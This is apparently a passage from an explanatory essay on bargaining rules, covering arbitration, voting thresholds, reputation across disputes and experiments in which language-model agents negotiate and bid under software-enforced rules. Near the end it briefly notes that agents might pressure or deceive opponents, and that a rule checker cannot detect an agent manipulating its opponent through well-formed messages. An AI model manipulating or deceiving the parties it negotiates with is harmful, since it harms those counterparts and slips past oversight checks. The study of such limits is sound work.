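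In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) study a rule under which two parties take turns proposing a set of possible deals, from which the other must choose. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, they reach an efficient compromise. Like having one child cut the cake and the other pick a piece, the rule takes away the power of an ultimatum. But the result assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and reasons backwards correctly, and people and language models often fail to do so.

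### Letting an arbitrator decide

A designer can instead have an outsider decide the outcome if the parties fail to agree. This saves the surplus, but it also gives the parties less reason to reach a deal themselves.

In the game of chicken, Ann and Ben could each hold out for 70 or settle. If both held out, they got nothing, and each earned 42 on average. Suppose an arbitrator now divides the 100 equally when both hold out, and the procedure costs each of them 10. Holding out is then better whatever the other party does, because it brings 40 rather than 30 if the other holds out and 70 rather than 50 if the other settles. Both therefore always hold out, every dispute goes to the arbitrator, and each party gets 40, slightly less than the average of 42 without arbitration.

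A cheaper arbitrator would help. If arbitration cost each party 5, both would still hold out, but each would get 45. A poor fallback is the worst choice, because the average payoff drops from 42 to 30 as the fallback rises from nothing towards 30. Above 30, the parties receive the fallback itself, so it has to exceed 42 to be better than none.

Conventional arbitration can also discourage concessions before the hearing. If the parties expect the arbitrator to split the difference between their last positions, each unit that Ann concedes lowers her award by half a unit. *Final-offer arbitration* is meant to prevent this by requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's last offer unchanged. A party that makes an extreme demand then risks losing to a more reasonable offer.

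How far this brings the offers together depends on how predictable the arbitrator is. Suppose the arbitrator will pick the offer closer to a fair share for Ann, which the parties think is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70. If Ann asks for *a* and Ben offers her *o*, she wins with probability

(70 − (*a* + *o*)/2) / 40

Asking for one more unit increases her award if she wins but makes winning less likely. The two effects balance for both parties when she asks for 70 and he offers 30. Their offers are still 40 apart, the full range of the arbitrator's possible views. If that range were 45 to 55, she would ask for 55 and he would offer 45. A more predictable arbitrator therefore brings the offers closer together, but also gives the parties less reason to fear a hearing.

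Even the wider range puts little pressure on the parties to settle before the hearing. If Ben dislikes gambles as much as in the earlier example, where his utility was the square root of his money, he would accept about 48 to avoid an even chance of 30 or 70. He would give up only 2 of his expected 50 to avoid the hearing, whereas an impasse would cost him all 50.

This reasoning fits a laboratory comparison published in 1992, in which the economists Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. There were far fewer disputes when there was no arbitrator and failure left both players with nothing. Final-offer arbitration may still produce more moderate offers at the hearing, but these results give little reason to expect fewer hearings. Arbitration suits talks where an impasse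 would do great harm, but designers should expect people to use it.

### Voting rules for three or more parties

With three or more parties, the designer must also decide how many of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) shows how much this choice matters when parties can bind themselves.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are dividing 100, and each round of delay cuts its value by a tenth. At the start of a round, each person can try to commit to a minimum share for that round, and every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. One of them, chosen at random, then proposes a division, and the other two vote on it.

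Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which each party commits to a demand so large that a deal can meet only one of them. If two or three of these commitments hold, the round ends without a deal.

| Chance that a commitment holds | Share that each party demands | Chance of a deal in each round | Average loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41 | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 45 | 50% | 9 |
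| 80% | 68 | 10% | 46 |

Neither party can escape this by moderating its demand alone. In the middle row, Ben would have to lower his demand from 45 to 27 to make a deal possible when both commitments hold, but each party can already expect about 27 from waiting for the next round.

With three parties, there can also be a better equilibrium, in which each demands a third and they agree at once. It exists only if commitments hold at least 63% of the time. When they are less reliable, a party gains by demanding more than a third and hoping that another's commitment fails. The aggressive equilibrium gets worse with more parties. With five parties and commitments that hold half of the time, the chance of a deal falls to 19% per round and the loss rises to 30.

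If two votes out of three are enough, agreement is immediate. Suppose Ann is proposing, and Ben has committed to demanding 45 and Cara 44. Ann needs only one of them, so she chooses Cara, who demands less, and Ben gets nothing. Ben would have done better to demand 43, but then Cara would have done better to demand 42. This undercutting continues until nobody demands more than waiting is worth to them. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the same undercutting leads to immediate agreement under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all votes but one.

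In the three-party example, the proposer keeps 70, one partner gets 30 and the party left out gets nothing. All three have equal prospects before the proposer is chosen at random, and none can end up worse off than with no deal. In many real decisions, however, a majority can leave the minority worse off than before.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity, using copies of one language model to represent three groups. One group chose a single final offer, all three voted on it, and each received a known fallback if the vote failed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under each rule, in two versions. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and each of those 15 left at least one group worse off than its fallback. Unanimity passed only two offers, both of which benefited all three groups.

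Requiring unanimity protected the minority, but the groups missed almost every chance of a better deal, even though nobody had committed to anything. A second set of games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba, suggests why. In one game, the three groups would have received 41, 42 and 42 if the vote failed. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative, who controlled the offer, proposed one worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. The second representative voted no, so the groups received only 41, 42 and 42. Another plan would have given the proposer's group 57 and still left both other groups better off.

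The proposer had failed to work out how the others would vote, which is the simplest step in backward induction. As a small remedy, Ali tried showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. The proposer was reminded that it needed three votes both with and without this count, so the count itself caused the increase.

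Even with the improvement, the model did no better than chance. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a random choice would have offered one of them half the time. The representative at risk had asked for such a plan in all 60 games. A rule that automatically put that request to the vote might work better than the count, but Ali did not test one. The same model played all three roles, and every payoff was public.

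### One reputation in several disputes

Rules about who can see a concession also affect how talks end. A party that bargains with several others may lose every dispute by conceding in one. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) extends Abreu and Gul's war-of-attrition model to one party that faces two opponents at once. The central party is either obstinate in both disputes or flexible in both, and everyone sees any concession.

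Suppose Ann is contesting one sum of 100 with Ben and another with Cara, and each side demands 60. The chance of being obstinate is 5% for Ann, 2% for Ben and 10% for Cara. If Ben and Cara could not see each other's dispute with Ann, Ben would give in to Ann immediately 60% of the time, and Ann would give in to Cara immediately 50% of the time. Ann could expect 52 from the first dispute and 40 from the second, or 92 in all.

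When the disputes are public, giving in to Ben shows Cara that Ann is flexible, so Ann then immediately gives in to Cara as well. Cara can therefore do nothing at first while Ann and Ben hold out against each other. Waiting now delays both of Ann's deals, but only Ben might give in during this phase, so she is willing to wait only if he concedes faster than he would in a separate dispute. That makes his reputation grow faster if he holds out, so he needs to give in at the start only 20% of the time instead of 60%. Ann's total falls to 84. Cara's expected payoff also falls, from 50 to about 45, because the longer delay uses up some of the surplus.

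If the dispute with Cara is three times as large, Ann gives in to both opponents at the start about a quarter of the time. Her total payoff falls from 172 to 160, while Ben's rises from 40 to 45. Ben, the weakest party, gains because Ann has more at stake in her dispute with Cara. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest this may explain why small creditors can get good terms from a government that is also negotiating with larger ones.

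Linking the disputes makes no difference if the central party starts with at least as strong a reputation as both opponents. Otherwise the central party never gains from the link and can lose, so it has a reason to keep its negotiations confidential. Hiding only the terms may not be enough. In one version of the model, the central party can be forced to concede at once because the second opponent learns that the first dispute has ended, even without learning who gave way. A company that uses the same agent with thousands of suppliers could face the same difficulty, since suppliers who share information will treat the agent's behaviour in one negotiation as evidence about all the others.

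### Rules that software can enforce

None of these rules works if the parties disagree about whether somebody made an offer. In ordinary conversation, a language model that mentions a price may be offering it, suggesting it or quoting the market. Bergemann and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving their agents separate tools for making a binding offer at a stated price, accepting or rejecting an offer, sending a non-binding message, and ending the talks. Negotiations stopped after ten rounds if nobody had accepted an offer or left.

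Clear offers did not stop agents from making bad deals. When no price could suit both sides, sellers using GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5% of their talks with OpenAI's o3, the toughest buyer, and sellers using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 was both buyer and seller, the seller never accepted a loss. The agents had instructions to calculate the value of every deal and refuse any loss. But because the offers were machine-readable, a developer could add a program that blocks any acceptance beyond the agent's limit.

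Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, reach a similar conclusion from 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest group never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models.

They also tested letting agents send only numbers, which changed who gained, in different directions for different companies' models. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini negotiated, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 42% to 51%, while two of Google's models shifted the division towards sellers. Banning messages to prevent pressure or deception can therefore also change how the surplus is divided. Delay was a bigger problem than impasse in these talks. Although 98.9% of them ended in agreement, the agents took about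 three rounds on average where theory predicts 1.25, and under the assumed costs of delay, this lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose building such rules into Agent2Agent, a standard introduced by Google that lets agents from different companies exchange messages. Under their rules for alternating offers, each offer must state its turn number and the turn on which the talks will end. Nobody can change that final turn once the talks have started. A checking program between the two agents returns any message that breaks a rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. It marks messages that look like mistakes, including an offer worse for its sender than the previous one, but still delivers them.

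They tested the program on talks over two issues. Trading one issue for the other was worth 400 to the two sides combined, and splitting both evenly was worth 300. The table shows averages over 30 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal.

| Model | Share of best result, rules only | Share of best result, rules and checker | Spread, rules only | Spread, rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
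| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 76% | 78% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 83% | 7 points | 6 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the results. The checker made the smaller model's results more consistent but hardly changed the average for either model. The difference in spread for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. Every negotiation under the rules succeeded even without the checker, so the test could not show whether checking prevents breakdowns.

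An auction experiment tested whether models bid honestly. Three agents submitted sealed bids, and the winner paid the second-highest valuation, so no bidder could gain by misstating what the item was worth to it. The item always went to the agent that valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid equaled the winner's true value in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1, it did so in only one, although it was usually close. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents will bid their true values just because that is their best strategy.

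Talks among three agents went much worse, with agreement in 1 of 24 attempts. The agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for the small model they used, and suggest letting a majority decide. They had planned to compare talks with and without formal rules, but a program error gave the agents the same strict instructions in every case, so the failures are weak evidence about the effect of the rules.

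The checker can enforce only what a program can read, so it would not detect an agent that manipulated its opponent in well-formed messages. The rules also define the end of a negotiation but do not stop either side from starting another a minute later, so the parties still need some other reason to believe that a refusal is final.
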